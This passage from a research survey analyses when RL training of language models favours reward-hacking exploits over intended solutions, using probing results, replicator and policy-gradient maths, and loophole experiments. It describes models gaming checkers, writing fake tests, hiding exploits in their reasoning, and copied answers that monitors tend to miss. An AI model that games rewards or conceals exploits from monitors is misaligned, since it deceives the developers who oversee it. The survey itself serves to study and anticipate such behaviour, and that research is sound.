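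The main experiment used four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an older network built on GloVe word vectors. The models learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairings of target and shortcut. In one pairing, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pairing, Lovering and colleagues raised the share of counterexamples in steps from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. Models generally needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation between the ratio and this lowest share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to use the target even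 without counterexamples.

These results bear on the rival hypothesis that only the difficulty of the exploit matters. For every model except T5, the shortcut's code length alone predicted the outcome nearly as well as the ratio (−0.73 against −0.74 for RoBERTa, for example). The target's code length alone was a much weaker predictor. This may only reflect the choice of features, because each model's hardest shortcut had a code at least 15 times as long as its easiest one, while the targets differed by a factor of nine at most. The targets might matter more in an experiment where they varied as widely as the shortcuts.

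The strength of the correlation also depends on the outcome measured. In a later summary by Lovering that uses the average test score instead, the correlation is much stronger for GPT-2 (0.73) and nearly disappears for the GloVe network (0.14).

Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change while they trained their probes, whereas Voita and Titov kept ELMo fixed. The code lengths in Lovering and colleagues' work therefore measure how quickly the model learns each feature when fine-tuned on that feature alone. This probably makes them better predictors of fine-tuning, but forecasting requires a series of short training runs for each feature. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not show that making a feature more extractable causes the model to need fewer counterexamples. One could test this by first training a model on something that makes the target feature more extractable,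 then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

### A test with reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same pattern holds when a reward replaces the labels. They tested both of Lovering's ideas, which they called the *extractability hypothesis* and the *evidence hypothesis*, by training GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

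The model received the opening of a film review, with a few characters added at the front, and wrote a continuation. A separate classifier scored how positive the text was. Positive text earned a high reward when the prompt contained the target feature, and negative text earned one when it did not. Without counterexamples, the shortcut and the target always indicated the same sentiment, so the model could earn full reward by relying on either.

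Each of the six sentiment tasks used a different pairing of target and shortcut. The last column gives the share of counterexamples Cruz and colleagues needed in training to get a high reward on test prompts containing only the shortcut.

| Target | Shortcut | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
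| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, in second place | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, in first place | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

With 24,576 training prompts, these shares correspond to about 250 counterexamples for the film task, 1,200 for the rating task and 12,300 for the space-counting task. When training included no counterexamples, the average reward on test prompts with only one of the two features also rose with the ratio. Cruz and colleagues found similar trends when the reward depended on toxicity instead of sentiment, and when a small transformer had to write rising or falling sequences of digits.

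The exact shares are less certain than the overall trend. The ratios for the film and rating tasks each have an uncertainty of 0.05, so their ranges overlap and their order is uncertain. The 0.5 for counting spaces may not mean that the model learned the target. When half the prompts are counterexamples, three quarters of all prompts lack the target, and a model that always writes negative text is right on all of those. Cruz and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 did this, because its reward dropped sharply on prompts that contained both features.

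The training data included no prompts with only the target, and results on such prompts were mixed. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, but in most other tasks the model did not learn to produce positive text when only the target was present. It may have learned a separate response to each combination of features in the training data.

Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers rarely use a model that training has not improved. Their results therefore describe which feature a model uses if training succeeds. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance which runs will fail, and runs with a hard target may well fail more often.

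Each task had only one target and one shortcut, whereas a real training environment may have several loopholes. The models were also small. The largest, GPT-2 large, has about 774 million parameters, and Cruz and colleagues lacked the hardware to measure its code lengths, so they used those of the smaller GPT-2. This is a questionable substitute, since extractability can vary even between copies of one model. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) probed 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and found that the extractability of gender varied widely.

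No test published since 2025 appears to have examined whether extractability predicts feature use in a larger language model. The closest recent work, *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026), again used a small network, with four layers. Li pretrained it on two artificial datasets, one rich in regular patterns irrelevant to the later task and the other rich in useful cues. A score based on how well the network predicted its pretraining data favoured the first dataset in all three runs. In two of those runs, however, a probe for the later task was more accurate on altered test data after pretraining on the second dataset. A general measure of how much a model has learned therefore cannot replace measuring the feature in question.

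In the experiment by Cruz and colleagues, unlike in reward hacking, the reward always followed the target. It contained no flaw to exploit, and each counterexample reduced the reward earned by using the shortcut. An exploit usually earns full reward every time, so the runs without counterexamples are the closest comparison. GPT-2 could also already write both positive and negative text, so the experiment does not test whether a model will discover a rare exploit by chance. It is evidence that RL favours the cue that is easier to extract from the prompt.

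### Can a probe measure a preference?

Critics of probing object that a model can contain information without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models that encoded a property of the input even when that property was random noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats the objection. But Lovering and colleagues compare two features that are both present, predict which one the model will use after further training, and check the prediction against the model's behaviour, so they do not infer use from presence.

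A more serious difficulty is that extractability and use can move in opposite directions. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied training methods that discourage a model from relying on a known shortcut. They measured extractability by *compression*, the uncompressed length of the labels divided by the code length, so a higher number means a more extractable feature. Ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 39% on sentence pairs where word overlap gave the wrong answer, and the compression of the overlap feature was 3.2. One of the debiased models relied on the shortcut less, scoring 74%, but the shortcut was easier to extract, with a compression of 4.9. However, *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) presents a method that lowers the extractability of several such shortcuts.

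Mendelson and Belinkov probed their models after fine-tuning, so their finding does not contradict a forecast made from the model before fine-tuning. It does mean that an engineer who probes a model repeatedly during training cannot treat a shortcut becoming easier to extract as a sign that the model is starting to rely on it.

A probe can also appear to detect a concept that is absent from the activations if a correlated feature is present, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows. Lovering and colleagues guard against this by holding one feature fixed while probing for the other. They probe for the shortcut using examples that all lack the target, and for the target using examples that all contain the shortcut. This controls only for the two features they named, so a third feature correlated with either could still distort the result.

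Another problem is that code length depends on how many labelled examples the researcher has. In the invented example, the ratio of the easy code to the hard one is 0.62 after 200 labels and 0.40 after 800. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that changing the number of examples can even reverse a ranking of representations. When they probed three layers of ELMo for parts of speech, the lowest layer gave the shortest code with 461 examples and the longest with 474,838.

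Whitney and colleagues propose choosing an acceptable level of error first and then measuring the cost of reaching it. If $L(i)$ is the probe's expected loss on new data after training on $i$ examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss, the *surplus description length* is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\bigl(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Once the probe reaches the acceptable loss, more data should not change the sum. If it never reaches that loss, the researcher learns that the data are insufficient and that the sum is only a lower bound. Using this measure to predict shortcuts would hold both features to the same standard, though neither Lovering's team nor Cruz's used it.

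The choice of probe also matters, because a simple probe may miss a feature that the model could easily use, and a powerful one may learn the feature by itself. Voita and Titov found that their rankings held across ten probe settings. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) select the best probe for each representation by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it gives to the observed labels, averaged over its possible weights. The evidence is low if a probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. They found that linear probes were seldom the best choice for properties of single words.

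How easily a feature can be extracted predicts little about whether a model will use it if using it doesn't help with the task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied models trained to retrieve documents. The extractability of gender was mostly unrelated to retrieval performance, except on questions whose answers depend on gender, where the relationship was strong. When the researchers removed gender information from the activations, performance fell only on those questions, which is causal evidence that the models had used it. But the gap in performance between questions about men and questions about women remained, so something else caused it, perhaps the documents or the questions.

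### The need to name both features

Before researchers can calculate the ratio, they must define the target and the shortcut and label examples of each. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, lists the need to define properties in advance as one of the method's basic limitations. This limitation is minor when researchers already know which property they want to study, as in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), which uses description-length probing to study gender. It is much more serious for specification gaming, because engineers most need to predict the exploits they have not thought of.

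The evidence framework of Immer and colleagues measures how well a representation suits a labelled task, whichever features the probe uses. It does not require anyone to say which features are spurious, but an engineer would learn only that a model is well placed to earn the reward, not whether it will do so by the intended solution or by an exploit.

Even a known exploit can be hard to label. In the coding task of Deng and colleagues, the sentence that invites a fake test function appears under every problem, so there are no prompts without this cue to use as contrasting examples for a probe. An engineer could write some, but detecting the cue is only part of the exploit, because the model must also produce a test function that checks nothing. Training a probe to distinguish programs with real tests from programs with fake ones would measure how easily the model recognises a fake test, which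 may have little to do with how likely it is to write one.

The intended solution is often even harder to label. Lovering and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, so they knew which ones were grammatical. Labelling a long program or a research report requires someone to judge whether the work is correct, which the imperfect reward was meant to avoid. An engineer who could reliably label both the exploit and the intended solution could often use those labels to correct the reward. Extractability may therefore be most useful for suspected shortcuts that are easy to label in a small sample but laborious to check on every rollout. A forecast of exploits nobody has named has to start from what the model does when it attempts the task.

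## How reinforcement learning amplifies one rewarded strategy over another

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so a forecast of specification gaming can start from how often the model already produces honest solutions and exploits. How much these starting rates determine the outcome depends on how training uses reward to change the probability of each strategy. Two standard rules for making this change lead to some of the same predictions but differ sharply on others.

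### One prompt and three behaviours

Suppose a model responds to a single prompt in one of three ways. It solves the task, uses the exploit or fails. Solving and exploiting both earn a reward of 1, and failing earns 0. Write $\pi_k$ for the probability of behaviour $k$, $r_k$ for its reward and $\bar r=\sum_k\pi_k r_k$ for the average reward. In the simplest rule, a behaviour grows in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average:

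$$\frac{d\pi_k}{dt}=\pi_k(r_k-\bar r).$$

This is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, where $\pi_k$ is the share of a population that follows strategy $k$ and $r_k$ is that strategy's payoff. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026), for example, uses it to model how prediction strategies spread through a large population.

Write $E$ for the exploit and $I$ for the intended solution. The ratio between them changes according to

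$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_I}=(r_E-\bar r)-(r_I-\bar r)=r_E-r_I=0,$$

so it never changes at all. Training removes the failures, and the two rewarded behaviours divide the freed probability in the proportion they started with. If the model begins with 20% correct solutions and 0.1% exploits, the exploit ends at 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. If it begins with only 0.01% correct solutions and the same 0.1% exploits, the exploit ends at about 91%.

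The exploit was equally rare in both runs, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how hard the task was. This is the simplest form of the difficulty-gap hypothesis, with difficulty measured by how rarely the untrained model samples a behaviour.

The replicator equation is a special case of a more general identity. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as any property that one can score in a model's outputs, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. If an output's score $s$ stays fixed, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

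$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

In the Price equation from biology, the change in a trait's average under selection equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Let the trait $s$ be 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, and suppose that an update multiplies each probability by $1+\eta(r-\bar r)$, where $r$ is the reward, $\bar r$ is its average, and $\eta$ is a small step size. This multiplier is the relative fitness. If exploits earn a reward of 1 and have total probability $\pi_E$, the update changes $\pi_E$ by $\eta\,\pi_E(1-\bar r)$, which is one step of the replicator equation.

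Soubki and colleagues checked the identity on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and they measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. Their estimates closely followed the measured change over 100 updates. But they calculated $\omega$ by comparing the model before and after each update, so the identity describes a change that has already happened. Forecasting a change also requires a rule for predicting $\omega$.

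### Why the commoner behaviour can pull ahead

A language model doesn't store the probabilities of its behaviours directly. It calculates scores called *logits* and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_k=e^{\theta_k}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. In a small model with one logit $\theta_k$ per behaviour, raising $\theta_k$ slightly changes $\pi_j$ by $\pi_j(1-\pi_k)$ if $j=k$ and by $-\pi_j\pi_k$ otherwise. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

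$$\frac{\partial\bar r}{\partial\theta_k}=\pi_k(r_k-\bar r),$$

the expression that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) takes as its starting point. Plain policy-gradient training moves each logit at this rate.

The right-hand side looks the same as in the replicator equation, but here it is the speed of the *logit*. Under the replicator equation, each logit rises at the rate $r_k-\bar r$, regardless of how common the behaviour is. Under the plain gradient, a rare behaviour's logit rises more slowly because the model seldom samples it. The ratio now changes:

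$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_I}=(\pi_E-\pi_I)(1-\bar r).$$

When two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the more common one pulls further ahead as long as some attempts still fail. The research group Geodesic proves this and calls it a rich-get-richer dynamic. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise notes that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, gives larger updates to the likelier of two rewarded actions.

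The example has an exact solution. Dividing one logit's equation by the other's shows that $e^{-\theta_E}-e^{-\theta_I}$ stays constant throughout training. If the starting weights $e^{\theta_k}$ equal the starting probabilities, then with 20% correct solutions and 0.1% exploits, the constant is $1000-5=995$. The exploit's weight can therefore never exceed 1/995, barely above its starting weight of 1/1000, while the correct solution's weight grows without limit. When failures have fallen to 1%, the exploit's share is about 0.025%, a quarter of its starting value. If training instead starts with 0.01% correct solutions, exploits make up almost 99% at the same point and correct solutions about 0.04%.

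The same behaviour ends up more common under both rules, but the timing differs. The model with few correct solutions takes about five times as long as the other to reach a 50% chance of earning the reward under the replicator equation, and roughly 150 times as long under the plain gradient.

Neither rule exactly describes how real language models are trained. The replicator equation corresponds to the *natural policy gradient*, which corrects each step for how often the policy uses each parameter. GRPO makes no such correction, but its updates change billions of weights that all behaviours share, and "the exploit" covers many different texts. Geodesic lists other ways of parameterising the policy as an open question. The starting ratio is probably better evidence of which behaviour will dominate than of how soon it will do so.

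### One exploit that works on every prompt

A training run contains many prompts, and an exploit often works on all of them, while each solution works on only one. The hypothetical calculation below illustrates how this difference affects training.

Suppose a model is trained on $N=1{,}000$ prompts, and on each one it initially produces a correct solution 20% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. Assume at first that learning to solve one problem does not help the model solve the others, so each prompt's correct solution has its own logit. A single logit controls the exploit on all prompts. Correct solutions and exploits both earn a reward of 1, and training follows the plain gradient of the reward averaged over prompts.

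The logit of each solution then learns from one prompt in a thousand, so it rises at the rate

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times0.2\times(1-\bar r).$$

Every prompt updates the exploit's logit, so it rises at the rate $0.001\times(1-\bar r)$, five times as fast as the intended solution's. The exploit is 1/200 as likely on each prompt, but 1,000 times as many prompts update its logit.

If an update on one problem also raises the logit of every other problem's solution by a fraction $\tau$ of the increase in its own, each solution's logit rises $1+999\tau$ times as fast as it would without this transfer. The speeds are equal when $1+999\tau=5$, so $\tau$ is about 0.4%.

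That value also determines the final outcome in this model. Below it, the exploit eventually takes over on every prompt, and above it the correct solutions do. With no transfer, a constant like the one in the single-prompt case limits each correct solution's weight to 0.25, slightly above its initial 0.2, while the exploit's weight grows without limit. If each prompt also has its own logit for failure, the solve rate climbs from 20% to about 27%, then falls to about 14% by the time the exploit rate reaches one half. Because of the initial rise, the run would look healthy to an engineer who watched only the early solve rate.

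The number of prompts matters too. With no transfer between solutions, the exploit dominates once

$$N>\frac{\pi_I}{\pi_E},$$

or more than 200 prompts in this example. With a transfer of 0.25%, the threshold rises to about 400 prompts. If the transfer is 0.5% or more, no number of prompts is enough, because each new prompt helps the existing solutions at least as much as it helps the exploit.

A transfer of 0.5% seems easy to achieve, since learning to write correct loops in one exercise should help with many others. The calculation therefore gives some reason for optimism about a model that already solves a fifth of its problems, but much less when the problems are hard. If the solve rate starts at 0.01%, the exploit's logit rises 10,000 times as fast as each solution's when there is no transfer between solutions, and still ten times as fast when transfer is perfect.

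The assumptions favour the exploit in one respect, because a real loophole may need adapting to each problem. If only a fraction $\kappa$ of the practice on one prompt carries over to the others, then with many prompts the comparison is roughly between $\kappa\pi_E$ and $\tau\pi_I$. The model also treats all problems as equally hard, whereas a real run mixes easy and hard ones, and an exploit learned on hard problems could spread to easy ones. The choice of update rule matters even more, since the natural policy gradient would keep the ratio at 200 to 1 on every prompt, whether or not the exploit was shared. Measuring how much transfer occurs in practice requires fitting a model to training runs, as Deng and colleagues did with their SimHack simulator.

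### The chance of finding the exploit

The equations so far treat behaviours as continuous quantities, so an exploit with a starting probability of one in a billion begins to grow immediately. In real training, the model has to sample the exploit first. If each rollout uses the exploit with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An exploit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts has about a 23% chance of being sampled at least once in a training step of 256 rollouts, and a 64% chance in a step of 1,024. The chance of missing it over 20 steps of 256 rollouts is only 0.6%, so at this rate sampling delays the exploit by a few steps but rarely prevents it. An exploit that appears once in a million rollouts has only about a 5% chance of being sampled at all in 200 steps of 256 rollouts. Training experiments have measured how rarity affects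 the onset of exploitation.

Exploits may also be concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose the average exploit rate of 0.1% comes from the model exploiting the flaw 10% of the time on 1% of prompts. In a step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts on each, the chance of at least one exploit falls from 23% to about 12%. But when an exploit appears, it tends to appear more than once in the same group, which gives training a stronger signal.

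A model can become less likely to find the exploit as it learns to do the task. In the single-prompt example under the plain gradient, the exploit's probability fell from 0.1% to 0.025% as the correct solution took over, which reduced the chance of sampling the exploit at least once in 256 rollouts from 23% to about 6%.

A discovery also has to earn a positive advantage, which requires at least one failure in the same group. As *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows, if $n$ of $G$ rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets an advantage of

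$$\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}},$$

and each failure gets $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. Adding these up over all the rollouts that share some feature $F$ gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\,\bigl(f_{\text{success}}-f_{\text{failure}}\bigr),$$

where the two $f$ terms are the shares of successes and of failures that have the feature. An exploit that always works never appears among the failures, so any mixed group that contains it pushes its probability up.

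Training reinforces an exploit more strongly on harder problems, even though the exploit is no easier to find there. In a group of 16 rollouts on a nearly impossible problem, a lone exploit gets an advantage of about 3.9. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, the exploit typically shares its group with three honest solutions and gets an advantage of about 1.7. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, there is a 46% chance that all 15 other rollouts succeed and the exploit gets no reinforcement.

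*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold in a related setting, where an agent had to learn to switch rules after its own failures although its prior favoured staying. RL mostly strengthened the agent's existing tendencies below the threshold, but above it the agent learned to switch and did so across different rules. A larger training budget and repeated exposure to the same problems make the threshold easier to pass. A single formula fitted across thirteen training recipes predicted a held-out recipe that lay between the others, but not recipes with lower learning rates or new model sizes, so an estimate of onset from one set-up may not apply to another.

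### How normalisation magnifies small rewards

The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage creates another way for an easy behaviour to spread. Many training rewards combine a main part $v$, such as passing the tests, with a minor part $h$, such as good formatting:

$$r=(1-w)v+wh.$$

With a weight of $w=0.1$, the minor part seems unimportant. But dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the whole reward, so what matters is how much each part varies within the group. If the two parts are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_h$, the side reward's contribution to the advantage has a standard deviation of

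$$\frac{w\sigma_h}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma_v^2+w^2\sigma_h^2}}.$$

The advantage as a whole has a standard deviation of 1. For $\sigma_v=0.3$ and $\sigma_h=0.5$, the side reward's share is about 0.18, and it rises to 1 as variation in the main reward disappears. If the main reward is a simple pass or fail, $\sigma_v$ depends only on the solve rate:

| Solve rate | Spread of the main reward | Share of the side reward |
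|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1, so the shares are not percentages of a total. At a solve rate of 10%, for example, the main reward's share is 0.98. The table assumes large groups. At a solve rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct solution, and in those groups the side reward determines the entire update.

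In Deng and colleagues' coding task, code that compiles earns half a point. If 12 of 16 rollouts compile and none passes, GRPO gives those that compile an advantage of about +0.6 and the others −1.7. The advantages would be the same if compiling earned fifty points. So when a problem is too hard for the model, GRPO trains it to do whatever earns the partial reward as strongly as if that reward were large.

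Developers often discard or resample groups in which every reward is equal, as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes for groups of 16 completions. If a side reward varies within a group, the group passes this filter even when every rollout fails the task, because the rewards are no longer equal.

The effect also occurs on problems the model nearly always solves, where a small preference for short answers could matter. In the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a length penalty favours the shorter of two responses with equal correctness rewards. An undetected exploit that takes fewer tokens than a real solution would then earn slightly more. Under the replicator equation, even a small difference in reward makes the exploit-to-correct ratio grow exponentially. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would speed up this growth on prompts where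 every rollout passes, since the rewards then differ only because of length.

### When the exploit earns more

Geodesic also models an exploit that is more reliable than faithful work. In its example, a system can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and has a hack that always works, so the average rewards are 0.8 and 1. When the two behaviours start equally likely, training leads to the hack. When the hack starts rare enough, the system learns the faithful behaviour first, but more training still leads to the hack because the continuous equations always converge to the behaviour with the highest reward.

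*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a similar two-stage pattern in which RL first raises the probability of rewarded tokens that were already likely, and shifts towards rarer tokens with a higher reward only after prolonged training.

How long a low starting probability delays the hack depends heavily on the update rule. Suppose that only the faithful behaviour and the hack remain. Under the replicator equation, a hack that starts at 1% takes 23 units of time to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 35. Under the plain gradient, the times are about 270 and 2,500. Making the hack ten times rarer therefore makes the delay about one and a half times as long under the replicator equation, and nearly ten times as long under the plain gradient. An engineer deciding whether to train a habit out of a model before RL would want to know which result is closer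 to the truth, but the toy models cannot determine that.

Geodesic also simulated training with finite samples. Runs from the same starting point could end with different behaviours, depending on what the model happened to sample in the first few steps. For a given amount of training, some starting points that were safe under the smooth equations led to the hack in some sampled runs. In a comparison with two equally rewarded behaviours, larger batches and lower learning rates reduced this variation.

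A developer can also reduce the exploit's reward. The Reflection Team used a judge model to review software and terminal rollouts that had passed their automatic tests, and gave no correctness reward to any that the judge flagged as reward hacking. If a judge flags a share $q$ of exploits and nothing else, the exploit's average reward falls to $1-q$. The hard prompt starts with 0.01% correct solutions and 0.1% exploits. If $q$ is above 25%, the replicator equation predicts that correct solutions there will become as common as failures before exploits do. On an impossible problem, the exploit still grows for any $q$ below 1, because failing earns nothing.

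### Published models of how habits spread

Several researchers have modeled how traits become more common in training. Most of them study *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts to get the reward. Reward-seeking is broader than an exploit, because a reward-seeker may do the task honestly when that is the best way to score well. But like the shared exploit, it is one habit that could be useful on many tasks.

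*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a qualitative account in which a model's eventual patterns of thought depend on how likely they were at the start and on how well the resulting behaviour fares in training. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into equations. Each rollout is either reward-seeking, with probability $p$, or not, and the average reward in an environment is

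$$p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L,$$

where $s_R$ is the expected reward when the model thinks about reward and $s_L$ is the expected reward from its local skill at the task. Both skills improve with practice, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. On a single task, reward-seeking can take over if it scores better from the beginning and the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or if it starts out no better but improves much faster.

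For an exploit that always works, $s_R$ is 1 from the start and $s_L$ is the solve rate. The advantage of exploiting is then $1-s_L$, which is largest on hard tasks and shrinks as the model learns to solve them. The outcome of training therefore depends on how fast the exploit spreads compared with how fast the model learns to solve the tasks without it.

The model's main prediction is that adding environments makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, if reward-seeking carries over between environments better than local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the boundary for takeover is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The shared-exploit calculation shows the same pattern even without transfer between solutions, because its threshold $N=\pi_I/\pi_E$ doubles whenever the exploit's starting probability halves.

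Both results depend on the assumption about transfer. *Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that learning to do a task directly does not improve reward-seeking on that task. One commenter on the essay objected that the model should include a penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill, a network gains little from learning both.

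*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper also predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. With compute fixed, spreading the same number of rollouts over more environments leaves less practice for solutions that work in only one. Unlike the earlier essay, the paper checks its framework on real RL runs.

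The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of RL, after teaching each one that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader would reward. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain this, but one failed replication is not enough to tell which.

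Geodesic's model predicts that when two behaviours are equally rewarded, the one that is more common at the start of training will dominate. The model makes no prediction about the effect of diversity because it covers only one task.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the order of training affects what agents pursue. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and then offered each agent pairs of objects to see which one it went to first. Some features, such as a cross shape, influenced later choices more than others. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents strengthened their preference for it and learned less about the new features.

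Brown and Young predict these choices by describing an agent with a few numbers that represent what it values, then simulating how training would change those numbers. This method, *latent policy gradients*, predicted the agents' preferences well and also worked for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. It uses the whole training history rather than a single starting probability, so what an agent learned in the first stage acts as a prior for the second. Their only finding on variety was that agents trained on more distinct features went on to pursue more kinds of object.

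If coding models behave similarly, a model that first learns to solve problems honestly might be slower to adopt an exploit later, while an exploit that works in every stage would grow stronger with each one. The maze agents are weak evidence for this, since they were small image-processing networks and were always rewarded for the goal the researchers intended. But when two goals shared a feature, swapping the training stages could significantly change what the agent ended up preferring.

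## Training experiments that vary how hard the exploit is to find

When an exploit earns more reward than the intended solution, the equations for RL predict that making the exploit harder to find will delay exploitation but not prevent it. Researchers can test this by changing the exploit while keeping the task the same. Some have added steps the model must take before the exploit earns reward. Others have made the exploit easier to find by telling the model about it before training.

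### Measuring effort from early answers

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with planted loopholes and measured how much of its written reasoning a model needed to earn the reward. The maths tasks used about 24,000 hard problems. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. In another, the answer checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The coding tasks used 896 exercises. One version put the solution in the prompt with an instruction not to use it, and the other gave full reward to any program containing the keyword "else".

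The written reasoning often hid the exploit. Some models worked through a problem in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Others made a mistake, appeared to correct themselves at the last moment and gave the leaked answer.

The researchers' method, called TRACE, looks for exploitation by finding out how early the model could have answered. They cut the reasoning off at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and average the reward over a few sampled answers at each point. If $\bar R(u)$ is the average reward after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve,

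$$\int_0^1 \bar R(u)\,du.$$

The following invented figures show how the score separates a copied answer from a derived one.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |

TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average before training. This assumes that the model did not exploit the loophole before training. The researchers compared TRACE with a larger model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed exploits and false alarms. For a maths model trained on leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. For a coding model, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model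 scored below 0.1.

The researchers also suggest that TRACE can reveal loopholes nobody knew about. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the leaked problem number, but their prompt had already told it that exploited questions typically had hints at the beginning, so this is weak evidence.

TRACE measures "easier" in the sense of how little computation a behaviour needs once the model knows it, not how long training will take to find an exploit. It also needs tasks that require real reasoning, because a model that can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question will score highly without exploiting anything.

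### Leaked answers behind extra steps

In a smaller experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues varied how much work a model had to do to use a leaked answer. The easiest hint gave the answer directly, and the harder ones replaced it with a calculation of one, two or three steps, so that 12 might become 3 × 3 + 3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with each kind of hint.

With the direct hint, the model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation slowed its learning, but all four runs ended with an average reward close to 1.0, as the equations predict.

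The result supports a claim about timing, which is narrower than the researchers' view that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task. The researchers did not vary the maths problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have exploited the hints less if it had been better at the maths. Even the hardest hint needed only three steps of arithmetic, probably far less work than solving one of the problems. The difficulty gap therefore stayed wide in every run, and the result fits equally well with the hypothesis that only the exploit's difficulty matters. Telling the two hypotheses apart would require hints that take about as much work as the problems, or problems that the model can usually solve.

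Use of the harder hints was also easier to detect. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the trained model's reasoning caught many of the exploits that required a calculation, because the trained model had to write the calculation out. The monitor tended to miss copied answers. Making an exploit moderately harder may therefore give an engineer more time to notice it and more evidence of it in the model's reasoning.

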